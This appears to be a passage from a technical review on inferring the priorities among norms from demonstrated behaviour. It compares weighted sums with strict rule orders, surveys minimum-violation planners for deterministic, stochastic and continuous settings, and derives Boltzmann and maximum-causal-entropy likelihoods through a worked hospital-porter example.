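Halder and colleagues also avoid this problem by sorting violations into a limited number of bands. When their car overtakes a broken-down vehicle, there is one band for collisions, six for lack of progress and three for leaving the lane. Weights of 32, 4 and 1 then reproduce the ranking exactly, because 4 is more than 3 and 32 is more than 6 × 4 + 3 = 27. Their solver therefore replaces the ranked problem with a single objective. Bands also remove the sensitivity to tiny differences, but they can reverse a preference. In the same example,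 one trajectory makes slightly better progress than another but ends up further out of the lane. The strict order on the exact violations favours the first trajectory, while the order on the bands favours the second.

### A choice that no weights explain

Weights also have a limitation that does not depend on how large they are. Suppose a porter in another building can choose among three routes:

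| Route | Wet steps | Overdue steps | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 10w_D |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6w_W + 6w_D |
| C | 10 | 0 | 10w_W |

No route dominates another. No positive weights give B the lowest weighted sum of violations, even though it looks like a reasonable compromise. The average of the sums for A and C is 5w_W + 5w_D, which is always less than B's sum. At least one of A and C has a sum no higher than that average, and therefore lower than B's.

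The options that no other option dominates make up the trade-off frontier, or Pareto front. On a graph with wet steps on one axis and overdue steps on the other, B lies above the straight line from A to C. The frontier is therefore non-convex at B, so a weighted sum never selects B. If B had four steps of each kind instead of six, it would lie below the line, and equal weights would select it.

If the porter repeatedly chooses B, that is evidence against a weighted sum of these violation costs and against a strict order, which would select A or C. The porter may be trying to keep the larger of the two violations as small as possible, or may find each extra step worse than the one before. If each violation cost is the square of the number of steps, for example, equal weights give B a total of 72 and the other routes 100 each. A weighted sum would then fit the choice, but with a different violation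 cost. A rulebook that leaves W and D uncompared permits A, B and C, so it does not explain the choice.

The porter's original building cannot provide this kind of evidence, because each route there breaks a different norm and so has the lowest weighted violation under some set of weights.

### Uncertain outcomes

When outcomes are uncertain, the usual approach is to apply the weights to expected violations. Weights that imitate a strict order when outcomes are certain may then no longer do so, because the expected number of violations can be a fraction. With weights of 81, 9 and 1, a one-in-ten chance of a single wet step adds 0.9 to the weighted total, which is less than the 1 added by an overdue step. A porter with these weights would therefore risk the wet step to avoid one overdue step, whereas a porter with a strict order on expected violations would accept any delay to avoid even a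 tiny chance of a wet step.

Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, avoids this extreme by giving each rule a risk measure and a threshold. The risk measure summarises the possible violations in one number, such as the average, the worst case or the average of the worst 5 per cent. The cost of an action for that rule is

max(0, risk − threshold).

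All actions below the threshold tie on that rule, so lower-ranked rules can decide between them.

Wongpiromsarn's example is a car travelling at 15 metres per second towards pedestrians on the pavement. The chance that someone steps into the road is 0.1 per cent if the car keeps its speed and 1 per cent if it slows gently, because some pedestrians think it is letting them cross. If the car brakes hard, the chance is 2 per cent, but it stops in time. The car can also move one metre sideways, which avoids a collision in every case. Avoiding pedestrians ranks above staying in lane, which ranks above both traffic flow and passenger comfort. The measure of a collision is the square of the impact speed, which is 225 at full speed and 175 after gentle slowing.

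| Tolerance for collisions | Tolerance for leaving the lane | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| Probability up to 0.1 per cent | None | Keep going |
| Worst case of at least 175 but below 225 | None | Slow gently |
| Probability below 0.1 per cent | Less than 1 metre | Brake hard |
| Probability below 0.1 per cent | 1 metre or more | Move sideways |

The ranking of the rules is the same in every row, so an observer who assumes the wrong tolerance can infer a badly wrong ranking. Suppose a driver keeps going because a 0.1 per cent risk of collision seems acceptable. An observer who assumes the driver tolerates no collision risk would have to conclude that the driver ranks avoiding pedestrians below both staying in lane and keeping traffic flowing.

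Thresholds can also make behaviour uninformative. If any actions are within every threshold, they are all equally good according to the rulebook, so the choice among them gives no evidence about priorities.

Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, used the same scheme for a simulated car merging between two others on a highway. The first trajectory made the car behind brake harder than the threshold allowed. Once the planner had found a trajectory within that threshold, reducing the braking further did not count as an improvement, and the planner moved on to the lower-ranked rules on headway and comfort. The final trajectory met every threshold except the one for comfort. Wongpiromsarn leaves learning the rules, thresholds and priorities from demonstrations to future work. An observer who attempted this would have to estimate a threshold for each norm as well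 as the ranking.

### The case for weights and the case for orders

The main argument for weights is that people make trade-offs. Few porters would keep a patient waiting for 800 steps to avoid three steps on a wet floor, yet a strict order with W above D requires that. Weights are also easier to fit to data, because a small change in a weight changes each route's total penalty only slightly.

But weights are hard to interpret. Halder and colleagues object that weights depend heavily on the scenario, are easy to misread and often need rescaling before anyone can compare them. Weighing speeding against passing too close to a cyclist, for example, requires deciding how many kilometres per hour over the limit are as bad as passing one metre too close, and few people have a clear opinion about that.

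Unlike weights, orders need no exchange rate between norms, and changing the units doesn't alter the ranking. Orders are also easier to read and to debate in public. Wongpiromsarn told Iowa State University that robots that sometimes have to bend rules had lacked "a principled way to justify these decisions". With a ranking, the designer can justify an action by pointing to the higher-ranked rule it protected.

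These advantages are smaller in practice. Thresholds and bands make orders more realistic, but they reintroduce units, because someone has to decide how many metres or seconds are acceptable. Rankings may also change with the setting, just as weights do. *ScenicRules* notes that different driving scenarios may need different rulebooks.

For inference, weights are usually the safer starting point if violations are bounded, because they can represent both trade-offs and a strict order. If the porter puts W strictly above D, the lowest ratio of W's weight to D's that fits the record rises as the porter takes longer detours. An observer who assumes the strict order from the start has to treat every journey across the wet floor as a slip, even if most of them happen when the detour is long.

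## Computing what the assumed demonstrator would do

To test a candidate set of priorities, the observer has to work out what a demonstrator with those priorities would do. This is easy in the porter's building, because there are only three routes. Most environments have far too many trajectories to list. A robot with four possible moves at each step has about a trillion possible sequences of 20 moves. A minimum-violation planner finds the best trajectory without listing them all, but an inverse method has to run the planner for each set of priorities it tests. The planner's speed therefore limits how many sets the observer can try.

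Planning for the porter is an ordinary shortest-path problem. Each step carries a penalty, such as w_W if the floor is wet, and a route planner can search for the path with the lowest total penalty. For norms that depend on the past, such as the gate norm, planners use a product model, which pairs each state of the world with the current states of the automata.

### One search for many norms

When every action has a certain outcome, the obvious method is to go through the subsets of norms, look for a trajectory that satisfies every norm in each subset, and keep the subset with the highest total reward. But n norms have 2ⁿ subsets, so ten norms could require 1,024 searches. The planner of Tůmová and colleagues needs only one search. It works in four steps:

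1. Translate each formula into a Büchi automaton, which accepts an endless sequence of labels if its run passes through certain "accepting" internal states infinitely often. For the norm "keep returning to region A", the automaton enters an accepting state on each visit to A.
2. Join the automata into one. They all read the same labels, while a counter goes round them in order. The counter waits at each automaton until that automaton reaches an accepting state, and then moves on. In the standard construction it has to stop at every automaton, so it can complete endless rounds only if the trajectory satisfies every formula. Here it may pass over some of them, which amounts to dropping those formulas. It collects a reward for each formula at which it stops.
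3. Form the product by pairing each state of the environment with each state of the joint automaton.
4. Search the product for the best repeating path. This consists of a finite opening followed by a cycle that the robot repeats forever. An outer search finds the accepting states that the robot can reach, and an inner search looks for the most rewarding cycle through each one.

The value of a run is the largest reward for a single round that the counter completes infinitely often. Tůmová and colleagues prove that the best run for any trajectory has a value equal to the sum of the rewards of the formulas the trajectory satisfies. They also show that if the inner searches take place in the right order, each can skip the states that earlier ones visited, so the whole search is only slightly slower than a standard one.

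In the second step, a broken norm's automaton may have no move for the next label, which would halt all the other automata as well. The planner prevents this by adding an extra internal state that the automaton enters when it has no move. The counter can then skip that automaton.

In the rescue mission, the best plan earned a total reward of 32. It left one captured unit behind because no plan could rescue both that unit and a particular other one. This conflict is hard to see from the map.

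The running time grows as |P| log |P|, where |P| is the size of the product. In the worst case, |P| is the size of the environment multiplied by 2 to a power proportional to the total length of the formulas. The exponential growth is therefore in the size of the automaton instead of the number of searches. The saving is largest for tasks such as "eventually visit A", whose automata do not need the extra state. For ten simple prohibitions like the porter's, there may be almost no saving. Each prohibition needs two states, for kept and broken, so the joint automaton has at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Searching it takes about as much work as 1,024 searches with one-state automata.

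The rewards affect only the numbers on the transitions. This is useful for an inverse method because an observer can try new priorities by repeating only the search, with the same automata and product.

In a large environment, even building the product once may take too long. Kamale, Yu and Vasile (2025), in *A\*-based Temporal Logic Path Planning with User Preferences on Relaxed Task Satisfaction*, generate the product's states only as the search reaches them. They use A\* search, which first explores the states with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. Their estimate is the automaton's distance from an accepting state, multiplied by a scaling factor. A\* is guaranteed to find the best path if the estimate never exceeds the true remaining cost, but they give up that guarantee for speed.

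Their planner also lets the user assign penalties to different ways of relaxing a task. In their example, a robot has to fetch bread and ice cream from a supermarket. If that is impossible, it can buy the bread at a local bakery for a penalty of 5, buy the ice cream at the nearest shop for 7, or leave out the ice cream for 12. The planner minimises path length plus λ times the penalties, so it may relax the task to avoid a long walk. An observer who assumed this kind of demonstrator would need to know or estimate λ as well as the penalties. They would also have to allow for the planner's errors, because a demonstrator may find a better path than the planner does.

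### Planning when outcomes are uncertain

Earlier planners for Markov decision processes could find the policy most likely to satisfy an LTL formula. But when norms conflict so that no trajectory can satisfy them all, every policy has zero probability of doing so, and all policies tie.

Kasenberg and Scheutz solve this by letting the agent also choose, at each time step, whether to keep or suspend each norm. If the agent keeps a norm, its automaton reads the current label as usual. If the agent suspends it, the automaton ignores the label and stays in the same state, and the agent incurs a penalty equal to the norm's weight. The agent can therefore plan which time steps to skip.

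Each norm has its own automaton. A state of the product MDP consists of a world state and the current state of every automaton, and an action consists of an ordinary action and a choice to keep or suspend each norm. The transition probabilities come from the original MDP, since suspending a norm has no effect on the world. An extra state before the start lets the agent suspend norms at the first step too.

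The planner next has to ensure that the agent satisfies the norms in the long run, apart from the steps it skips at a penalty. To do this, it looks for end components, which are sets of states, with certain actions allowed in each, where the agent can stay forever and get from any state to any other. A vacuum-cleaning robot's routine of cleaning, docking and recharging could form one. An end component is accepting if an agent that keeps revisiting all of its states satisfies the acceptance conditions of the automata.

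The planner then computes costs by value iteration. This method starts with a rough estimate V of the future cost from each state and improves it repeatedly using the rule

V(x) ← min_u Σ_{x′} T(x, u, x′) [W(x, u, x′) + γV(x′)].

Here x and x′ are states of the product, u is a combined action, T gives the probabilities, and W is the total weight of the norms that the agent suspends. For each state, the rule finds the action with the lowest sum of immediate cost and expected discounted future cost. The planner applies this rule first within each accepting end component and then to the whole product. States from which the agent cannot reach any accepting end component keep the maximum cost, which is the cost of suspending every norm forever.

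The lowest-cost actions may never take the agent to a state that it has to visit infinitely often, so it might put off a duty forever. One solution is to have the agent occasionally choose a random action from those that keep it inside the component. Kasenberg and Scheutz found it better in practice to remove all but the lowest-cost actions and then look for accepting end components again, which worked in every environment they tried.

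After every transition, the agent also reconsiders which past steps to skip, because the best choice can depend on what happens next. Under the gate norm, for example, a walker might open the gate at step 3 and not have shut it at step 4. Skipping step 4 gives the smallest violation if the walker shuts the gate at step 5, but skipping step 3 does if the gate stays open.

The agent keeps a list of all the product states that fit its history, along with the lowest violation it could have accumulated in reaching each one. After each transition, it picks the state with the lowest total of past and expected future violation. An observer can use the same method to measure the violation in a recorded trajectory.

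Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that their method takes time and memory exponential in the number of norms. With ten norms and three internal states per automaton, each state of the world becomes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states of the product, and each ordinary action becomes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combined actions, so each pairing of a world state with an action becomes about 60 million pairings. They suggest using heuristics to identify the norms likely to be relevant, so that the planner can ignore the rest.

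The product and its end components do not depend on the weights, so the observer can reuse them when trying new weights and repeat only the steps that involve costs. But for large sets of norms, even one round of value iteration may be impractical.

The difficulty remains when a strict order replaces the weights. *Stochastic Games with Lexicographic Reachability-Safety Objectives* (2020) analyses games of chance against an opponent, where a player has a ranked list of states to reach or avoid. The best strategy may have to distinguish up to 2ⁿ − 1 situations for n objectives, or 1,023 for ten. Deciding whether the player can achieve a given list of probabilities is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The problem is easier when the number of objectives is fixed.

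### The vacuum-cleaning robot

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested their planner in a simulated home with two rooms. A person moves between the rooms with probability 0.125 at each time step and, in the first three scenarios, makes a new mess with probability 0.2. The robot has up to four norms: keep the rooms clean (weight 1), avoid damage to itself (200), don't let a human come to harm (40,000) and don't interrupt someone who is talking (5). The discount factor γ is 0.99.

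| Scenario | Norms | Violation costs | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cleaning | Cleaning | 100 for never cleaning again | Cleans, and docks when it needs to recharge |
| Puddle | Cleaning, damage | Wait: 2.9701. Vacuum: 200 | Waits for the puddle to dry |
| Broken glass, no warning possible | Cleaning, damage, injury | Ignore: at least 5,001. Vacuum: 200 | Vacuums up the glass |
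| Broken glass, warning possible | All four | Warn and leave the glass: 103.96. Vacuum: 200 | Warns the person and leaves the glass |

In the first scenario, the robot's battery runs down as it works. If the robot never docked, it would soon be unable to clean at all, so it leaves some dirt while it recharges.

The puddle dries up in three steps. If the robot waits, the room stays dirty for those steps, which gives a discounted total of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² = 2.9701. While it waits, the robot cleans the other room if the person makes a mess there.

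Ignoring the broken glass for one step carries a penalty of at least 1 + 40,000 × 0.125 = 5,001, because the person has a one-in-eight chance of walking in. In the last scenario, worked out earlier, nearly all of the 103.96 comes from leaving the glass on the floor forever.

An observer could turn each of these choices into a limit on the weights. The planner behaves sensibly with these weights in the scenarios, but the scenarios do not test whether people would make the same choices, and four norms in two rooms are too few to show how the method performs on a realistic set.

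### Which of the robot's weights act as ranks

The weights for injury, damage and cleaning meet the earlier condition for imitating a strict order. With the norm against interrupting added, the weights no longer meet it, as the costs below show. The cost of permanently violating a norm is 100 times its weight.

| Norm | One violation now | Violation at every step from now on |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | 40,000 | 4,000,000 |
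| Damage | 200 | 20,000 |
| Interrupting | 5 | 500 |
| Cleaning | 1 | 100 |

Injury outranks the other three norms together, since 40,000 is more than 20,000 + 500 + 100 = 20,600. Damage outranks cleaning alone, since 200 is more than 100, but not cleaning and interrupting together, which total 600. The robot would damage itself once rather than leave the rooms dirty and interrupt someone at every step for 41 steps. Interrupting does not outrank cleaning either, since one interruption weighs less than six steps of dirt.

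These comparisons assume that all the violations start at the same step. An injury 67 steps from now counts for about 20,400, so the robot would accept it to avoid breaking all three other norms from now on. An unlikely violation also counts for less, as it did for the porter. A 0.4 per cent risk of an immediate injury counts for 160, so the robot would take that risk to avoid one step of damage.

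The labels matter as well. The figure of 200 is calculated as if damage lasted a single step, although the robot's health never recovers. If the labelling function marked the robot as damaged from then on, the figure for vacuuming up the glass would be 20,000. Damage would then outrank cleaning and interrupting together, even though no weight had changed.

### Continuous motion

The planners described so far need a finite set of states, but a car can be at any point on the road and face any direction. In *Algorithms for minimum-violation planning with formal specifications*, Reyes Castro, Tůmová and colleagues (2014) add up rewards for robots that move between discrete states, and use strict priorities for vehicles in continuous motion.

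The algorithm for continuous motion is MVRRT\*, short for Minimum-Violation RRT\*. It adapts RRT\*, a standard method that explores a space by growing a tree of random points. Reyes Castro and colleagues describe the following loop:

1. Pick a random position and heading for the car.
2. Find the points already in the tree that are close to it.
3. Work out the fastest drive from each of these to the new point, and discard any drive that hits an obstacle.
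4. Connect the new point to the predecessor that gives the lowest level of unsafety, and use travel time to break ties.
5. Check whether any nearby point would now do better with a route through the new point, and reconnect it if so.

The algorithm stores each point with the states of the automata for the rules, so it builds the product as the tree grows. Adding a point takes time proportional to m² log n, where n is the number of points so far and m reflects the size of the joint automaton. As n increases without limit, the trajectory converges to the best one with probability 1.

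In practice the search has to stop at some point, and when it stops can greatly affect which route it returns. Reyes Castro and colleagues ranked the rule against driving on the pavement first and the rule against crossing solid lines second. The rules on direction and on crossing dotted lines shared third place. In one run, the best route after 60 seconds of computing had a level of unsafety of 28.3 for the rules in third place. After 120 seconds, the planner had found a much longer route that cut this to 1.6. In another run, an early solution crossed a solid line twice, and a later one only once.

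Suppose a driver takes the first of these routes, with a level of 28.3. An observer who stops the planner after 60 seconds will conclude that the driver is minimising violation, but one who waits for 120 seconds will conclude that the driver made a mistake or was in a hurry. An observer should therefore check that the predicted trajectory has stopped improving before inferring the driver's priorities.

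Reyes Castro and colleagues also ran the algorithm on a self-driving golf cart at the National University of Singapore. Travelling at about 10 km/h, the cart moved into the oncoming lane to pass a stalled vehicle and then returned to its own lane. Because the road curved, the shortest route would have kept the cart in the oncoming lane longer.

### Turning a strict order into one number

Planning with a strict order of norms usually means solving a series of problems. The planner first minimises violation of the highest-ranked norm, then minimises violation of the second without increasing violation of the first, and so on down the list. Twelve norms therefore require twelve searches, each with one more constraint than the last.

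Halder and colleagues replace the series with a single search. They give each norm enough binary digits to write the number of its highest violation band. They then join the digits together, with the highest-ranked norm on the left. If norm i has mᵢ bands of violation, it needs

bᵢ = ⌈log₂(mᵢ + 1)⌉

digits, where the brackets mean rounding up. The score of a trajectory is the sum of its band numbers, each multiplied by 2 to the power of the number of digits to its right. In a computer, this multiplication is just a shift of the digits to the left, so the method is called bit-shifting.

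In the example of the car behind a broken-down vehicle, collisions need one digit, lack of progress needs three and leaving the lane needs two. This is where the weights of 32, 4 and 1 come from. Halder and colleagues compare five trajectories:

| Trajectory | Bands (collision, progress, lane) | Binary digits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and returns to the lane | (0, 1, 1) | 0 001 01 | 5 |
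| Passes but does not return | (0, 1, 2) | 0 001 10 | 6 |
| Gets furthest but does not return | (0, 1, 3) | 0 001 11 | 7 |
| Stays in lane and makes little progress | (0, 5, 0) | 0 101 00 | 20 |
| Hits an obstacle | (1, 4, 0) | 1 100 00 | 48 |

No amount of lower-ranked violation can spill over into a higher-ranked norm's digits, because each norm has enough room for its worst band.

The planner searches by random sampling because the score jumps between whole numbers, leaving no smooth slope to follow towards the minimum. It starts with one sequence of steering and acceleration commands, tries many random variations, and moves towards those with the lowest scores. It repeats this with smaller and smaller variations, then returns the best trajectory it has found.

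Halder and colleagues tested their method with twelve rules on 1,750 scenarios from CommonRoad, a collection of traffic situations for testing planners. Their method took 0.38 seconds on average, compared with 4.9 seconds for the series of searches. The series also failed to find an acceptable trajectory in 51.3 per cent of the scenarios, because too few random samples met the constraints from the earlier stages. When both methods found a solution, the solutions were almost equally good.

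The bands introduce errors. In a simpler test problem with eight norms and five bands for each, the planner violated the second norm more than it would have under the exact strict order. This allowed it to satisfy the third norm, which it would have had to break under the exact order. An observer might take this as evidence that the third norm ranked above the second. Across 10,000 random versions of the problem, the errors shrank as the number of bands increased.

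Random sampling adds a smaller error. In the same 10,000 problems, the planner's scores were on average 0.26 per cent above the true minimum. On the traffic scenarios, Halder and colleagues compared the planner with five other solvers that used about the same number of samples. It did at least as well in 74 to 93 per cent of cases, depending on the solver, so the strongest competitor found a better trajectory about a quarter of the time.

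Planning can be faster if the priorities don't have to be strict. The controller in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* groups its rules into four tiers with widely separated penalty weights: safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency. Its median planning time was 28 milliseconds in tests on 150 recorded traffic scenarios, but the set-up differs too much for a direct comparison with bit-shifting.

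This controller squares each violation before applying the weight, so very small violations add almost nothing to the total penalty. Suppose the weights of two tiers are 1,000,000 and 1. A violation of 0.01 in the higher tier adds a penalty of 100, the same as a violation of 10 in the lower tier. The controller's designers state that its weights favour the higher tiers without imposing a strict order. In their tests, compliance even with the safety rules settled slightly below 100 per cent. An observer who assumed a strict order would misinterpret these small safety violations as evidence that safety ranked low.

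### Planning for many candidate priorities

Even with a fast planner, inference is slow if the observer has to run the planner for every possible ranking. Twelve norms have 12! = 479,001,600 strict orders. At 0.38 seconds each, planning for all of them in a single traffic scenario would take almost six years. Allowing rulebooks that leave some rules uncompared adds more candidates, and for each of these the planner may have to return several trajectories, none better than the others.

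The observer can reduce the work by generating a varied set of trajectories once and recording how much each violates each norm, as in the table of the porter's routes. Testing new priorities then takes only arithmetic, because the violations do not change. But the result depends on which trajectories are in the set. The observer cannot learn from the demonstrator's rejection of a trajectory that the set leaves out. And if the set includes a trajectory that the demonstrator never thought of, the observer may mistake an oversight for a preference.

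## Turning the planner into a likelihood

A planner gives the best course of action for each candidate set of priorities. To compare candidates, the observer also needs the probability of the demonstrator's actual behaviour under each one. This probability, as a function of the weights or the order, is the likelihood.

### The perfect minimiser

If the demonstrator always follows the best plan, that plan has probability 1 and every other trajectory has probability 0. If several plans tie for best, they can share the probability equally.

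No fixed weights would lead a perfect minimiser to make all twenty of the porter's journeys, so the whole record has a probability of zero whatever the weights are. The observer therefore cannot tell whether some weights fit the record better than others.

Deleting the one journey across the wet floor in layout 2 hardly helps. If the route through the private ward has the highest total, a ratio w_W/w_D of 4/3 makes the other two routes tie in layout 1, which gives the ten journeys there a probability of (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.001. Every other ratio, even 1.33, still gives them a probability of zero, so the observer would have to conclude that the ratio is exactly 4/3.

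### Allowing for mistakes

The usual solution is a soft version, in which cheaper trajectories are more probable but no available trajectory is impossible. When actions have certain outcomes, the formula is

p(τ | w) = exp(−β w·v(τ)) / Z(w).

Here v(τ) is the list of violation costs for the trajectory τ, and w·v(τ) is their weighted sum. The precision β measures how reliably the demonstrator picks trajectories with a lower weighted sum. Z(w) is the sum of exp(−β w·v(τ′)) over all available trajectories τ′, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

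Suppose the porter's weights are 3 for the private ward, 1 for the wet floor and 0.5 for delay. In layout 1, the three routes then have weighted totals of 6, 3 and 2. With β = 1, the exponentials of the negated totals are 0.0025, 0.0498 and 0.1353, and dividing each by their sum gives the first row of the table.

| Layout and precision | Private | Wet | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout 1, β = 1 | 0.013 | 0.265 | 0.721 |
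| Layout 2, β = 1 | 0.006 | 0.119 | 0.876 |
| Layout 3, β = 1 | 0.035 | 0.705 | 0.260 |
| Layout 1, β = 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Layout 1, β = 5 | under 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.993 |

If the journeys are independent, the likelihood of the record is the product of the probabilities of the twenty choices. With these weights and β = 1, it is about 0.00007. Any particular sequence of twenty choices is improbable, so this number is informative only when compared with the likelihood under other assumptions. Choosing at random among the three routes would make the record about 240,000 times less probable, and swapping the weights on delay and wet floors would make it about 73 million times less probable.

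The formula has two justifications, the first from the psychology of choice. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) traces it to Luce's choice axiom, under which the probability of choosing an option is its desirability divided by the total desirability of all the options. Making desirability an exponential function of reward, or here of negative cost, gives the soft formula. Roboticists call a person who chooses this way Boltzmann-rational.

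The second justification is caution in modelling. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), which models how people navigate and drive, relies on the principle of maximum entropy. The principle selects the most uncertain of the many probability distributions over trajectories that match the average violations in a record. Gleave and Toyer (2022) note in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this choice also minimises the expected logarithmic loss if an adversary picks the true distribution from those that fit the data. An observer can therefore use the formula without believing that people calculate exponentials.

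The soft formula also makes serious mistakes rarer than minor ones. In a simpler model, the porter might take the best route nine times out of ten and otherwise pick one of the others at random, which would make the private ward and the wet floor equally likely mistakes. With the weights above, the soft formula makes the wet floor about 20 times as likely as the private ward. All four of the porter's departures from the detour were across the wet floor, which would happen only one time in sixteen if the two mistakes were equally likely.

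### Precision and scale

In the formula, β and w appear only as a product. Weights of 3, 1 and 0.5 with β = 1 give the same probabilities as weights of 6, 2 and 1 with β = 0.5. Behaviour alone therefore can't determine both, so the observer has to fix one of the numbers, usually by setting either β or the weight of one norm to 1.

Doubling every weight does not change the behaviour of a perfect minimiser. In the soft version with β fixed, it makes behaviour more consistent. For example, the porter's probability of taking the detour in layout 1 rises from 0.72 to 0.88. Gleave and Toyer give the general result that multiplying a reward by a positive number leaves the perfectly optimal policy unchanged, but their corresponding theorem for soft policies does not allow this rescaling.

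This limits comparisons between people. If one porter's fitted weights are all twice another's, the first may care twice as much about the norms or may make fewer mistakes. Ratios between one porter's weights don't have this problem, as long as the same β applies to all of that porter's choices.

That condition can fail when the agent is still learning. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, stress that Boltzmann rationality models an inability to optimise, not learning or exploration. A new porter still learning where the corridors lead may become more reliable every week. A single β would then be too high for the first journeys and too low for the last.

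The predictions also depend on the size of the environment, because β multiplies differences in cost. In a building where every route involved twice as many violations, the costs in layout 1 would be 12, 6 and 4. The formula would then predict the detour 88 per cent of the time instead of 72 per cent, although the ratios between the costs would be the same. If people compare costs by ratio, weights fitted in a small building will predict more consistent choices in a large one than people actually make.

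### Which alternatives count

Z(w), and therefore every probability, depends on the list of available trajectories. Suppose the wet corridor is wide and the observer's map divides it into ten parallel lines of tiles, giving the porter ten near-identical wet routes, each costing 3. This change to the map alone raises the total probability of taking a wet route from 0.265 to 0.78 and lowers the probability of the detour to 0.21.

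The inferred weights would also change. To restore its earlier prediction, the observer's model would need the cost difference between the wet route and the detour to be larger by ln 10, or about 2.3. The observer would therefore infer a much stronger dislike of wet floors than before. The opposite error occurs if the observer omits a route. If the porter then takes that route, the formula gives the journey zero probability.

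Bobu and colleagues point out that this problem with duplicates is an old objection to Luce's axiom. It is worse for movement than for a choice between separate products, because a space of trajectories contains a continuum of similar alternatives. Their model, LESS, divides each trajectory's exponential by a measure of how many similar trajectories there are:

p(τ | w) ∝ exp(−β w·v(τ)) / Σ_{τ′} s(τ, τ′).

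The similarity s is highest for identical trajectories and falls towards zero as their features diverge. If the ten wet routes count as identical, each route's exponential is divided by ten, and the total for the wet floor returns to 0.265.

An online study tested the idea with a simple grid. In the control version, people could pass an obstacle on the left or on the right by equally short routes, and 47.5 per cent went left. In the other version, 37 people saw two more routes on the right, similar to the first. The standard formula predicted that the share going left would fall to 23 per cent, and LESS predicted that it would stay at 47.5. The actual share was 41 per cent, which differs significantly from the standard prediction but not from the LESS one. Neither model explains why people preferred one of the three right-hand routes to the other two.

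The correction also affects how much an observer learns from each demonstration. The standard formula gives too little weight to a demonstration in a crowded region of similar trajectories, because many nearby alternatives do about as well, and too much weight to one in a sparse region. But LESS is better only if people actually choose the way it assumes. In simulations with 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each model, Bobu and colleagues inferred the objective more accurately when they used the model that had generated the data, whichever it was.

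Real environments often have too many trajectories for an exact sum, so the observer estimates Z from a sample. Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide a robot arm as it carried a coffee mug, and repeated the inference with different random samples of trajectories. When the task was to keep the mug away from a laptop, LESS gave more consistent results from one demonstration with samples of up to 100 trajectories, but the advantage disappeared at 300. When they pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the standard formula was more consistent. They could not measure accuracy because they had no true objective to compare with.

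To use LESS for norms, the observer has to decide what makes two trajectories similar. Violation costs are an obvious choice, and they would group the ten wet routes together as intended. But they would also group two detours through opposite wings of the hospital if both made the porter four steps late, and a person might well regard those as separate options. Including each route's position in the comparison would distinguish them.

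Another approach is to compare demonstrations only with trajectories the observer already has. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, object that treating a demonstration as a choice among all possible behaviours requires a very large, possibly infinite, set of options. Their method instead treats each good demonstration as preferable to the trajectories the learner has produced so far. This makes the calculation practical, but the result still depends on which trajectories are used for comparison.

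### When outcomes depend on luck

When the same action can have different outcomes, extending the formula by multiplying each trajectory's exponential by the probability of its chance events gives wrong predictions, because it treats a lucky outcome as something the demonstrator can choose.

Suppose the porter can take either a short corridor or a detour with four overdue steps. The corridor is dry half the time and has ten wet steps the other half, and the porter can't find out which in advance. With the same weights and β = 1, the detour has a total weighted violation of 2, and the corridor has 0 or 10, so 5 on average.

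| | Corridor, dry | Corridor, wet | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Chance × exponential | 0.5 | 0.00002 | 0.135 |
| Prediction of the trajectory formula | 0.787 | under 0.001 | 0.213 |
| Prediction from expected cost | 0.024 | 0.024 | 0.953 |

The trajectory formula predicts that the porter will usually take the corridor and almost always find it dry, which is impossible because the floor is wet half the time. In the last row, the porter chooses between expected costs of 5 and 2, and chance then determines whether the floor is wet.

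The error is serious for inference because the trajectory formula never gives the detour a probability above two-thirds, whatever positive weights are put on delay and wet floors. The dry corridor always contributes 0.5 to the total. If a cautious porter took the detour on 95 days out of 100, no positive weights would reproduce that behaviour.

Gleave and Toyer make the same point with a gamble. An agent can reach its goal safely, or take a shortcut that leads to a loss of 100 half the time. If the agent discounts the future enough, the trajectory formula predicts the shortcut, even though the safe path has the better expected return. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, describe the resulting agent as overly optimistic. In their example, wind sometimes pushes a robot off course. Because the trajectory formula underweights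 the chance of this, it does not predict that the robot will correct its course afterwards.

Maximising the entropy of whole trajectories has a related fault. Part of that entropy comes from the environment, so maximising it favours places with many random outcomes, even if the demonstrator gains nothing from going there. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls this part "bonus entropy".

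In their work on inferring formulas, Kasenberg and Scheutz found a clear case where chance obscured a demonstrator's intent. The demonstrator wanted a good state to hold at all times, but its attempts to reach that state succeeded only 1 per cent of the time. In three short runs the demonstrator always tried, and the good state occurred once. The correct norm was among the best solutions in 2 of 20 searches when they scored only the states that occurred, and in all 20 when they scored the actions.

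### Choosing one action at a time

*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) introduced a version that avoids these errors. "Causal" means each action can depend on what has happened so far but not on what happens later. The entropy comes only from the demonstrator's choices, not from the environment's randomness. Researchers still build on this principle, for example in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026).

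On the product model, the calculation uses three equations:

Q(x, u) = Σ_{x′} T(x, u, x′) [W(x, u, x′) + γV(x′)]

V(x) = −(1/β) log Σ_u exp(−βQ(x, u))

p(u | x) = exp(−β[Q(x, u) − V(x)]).

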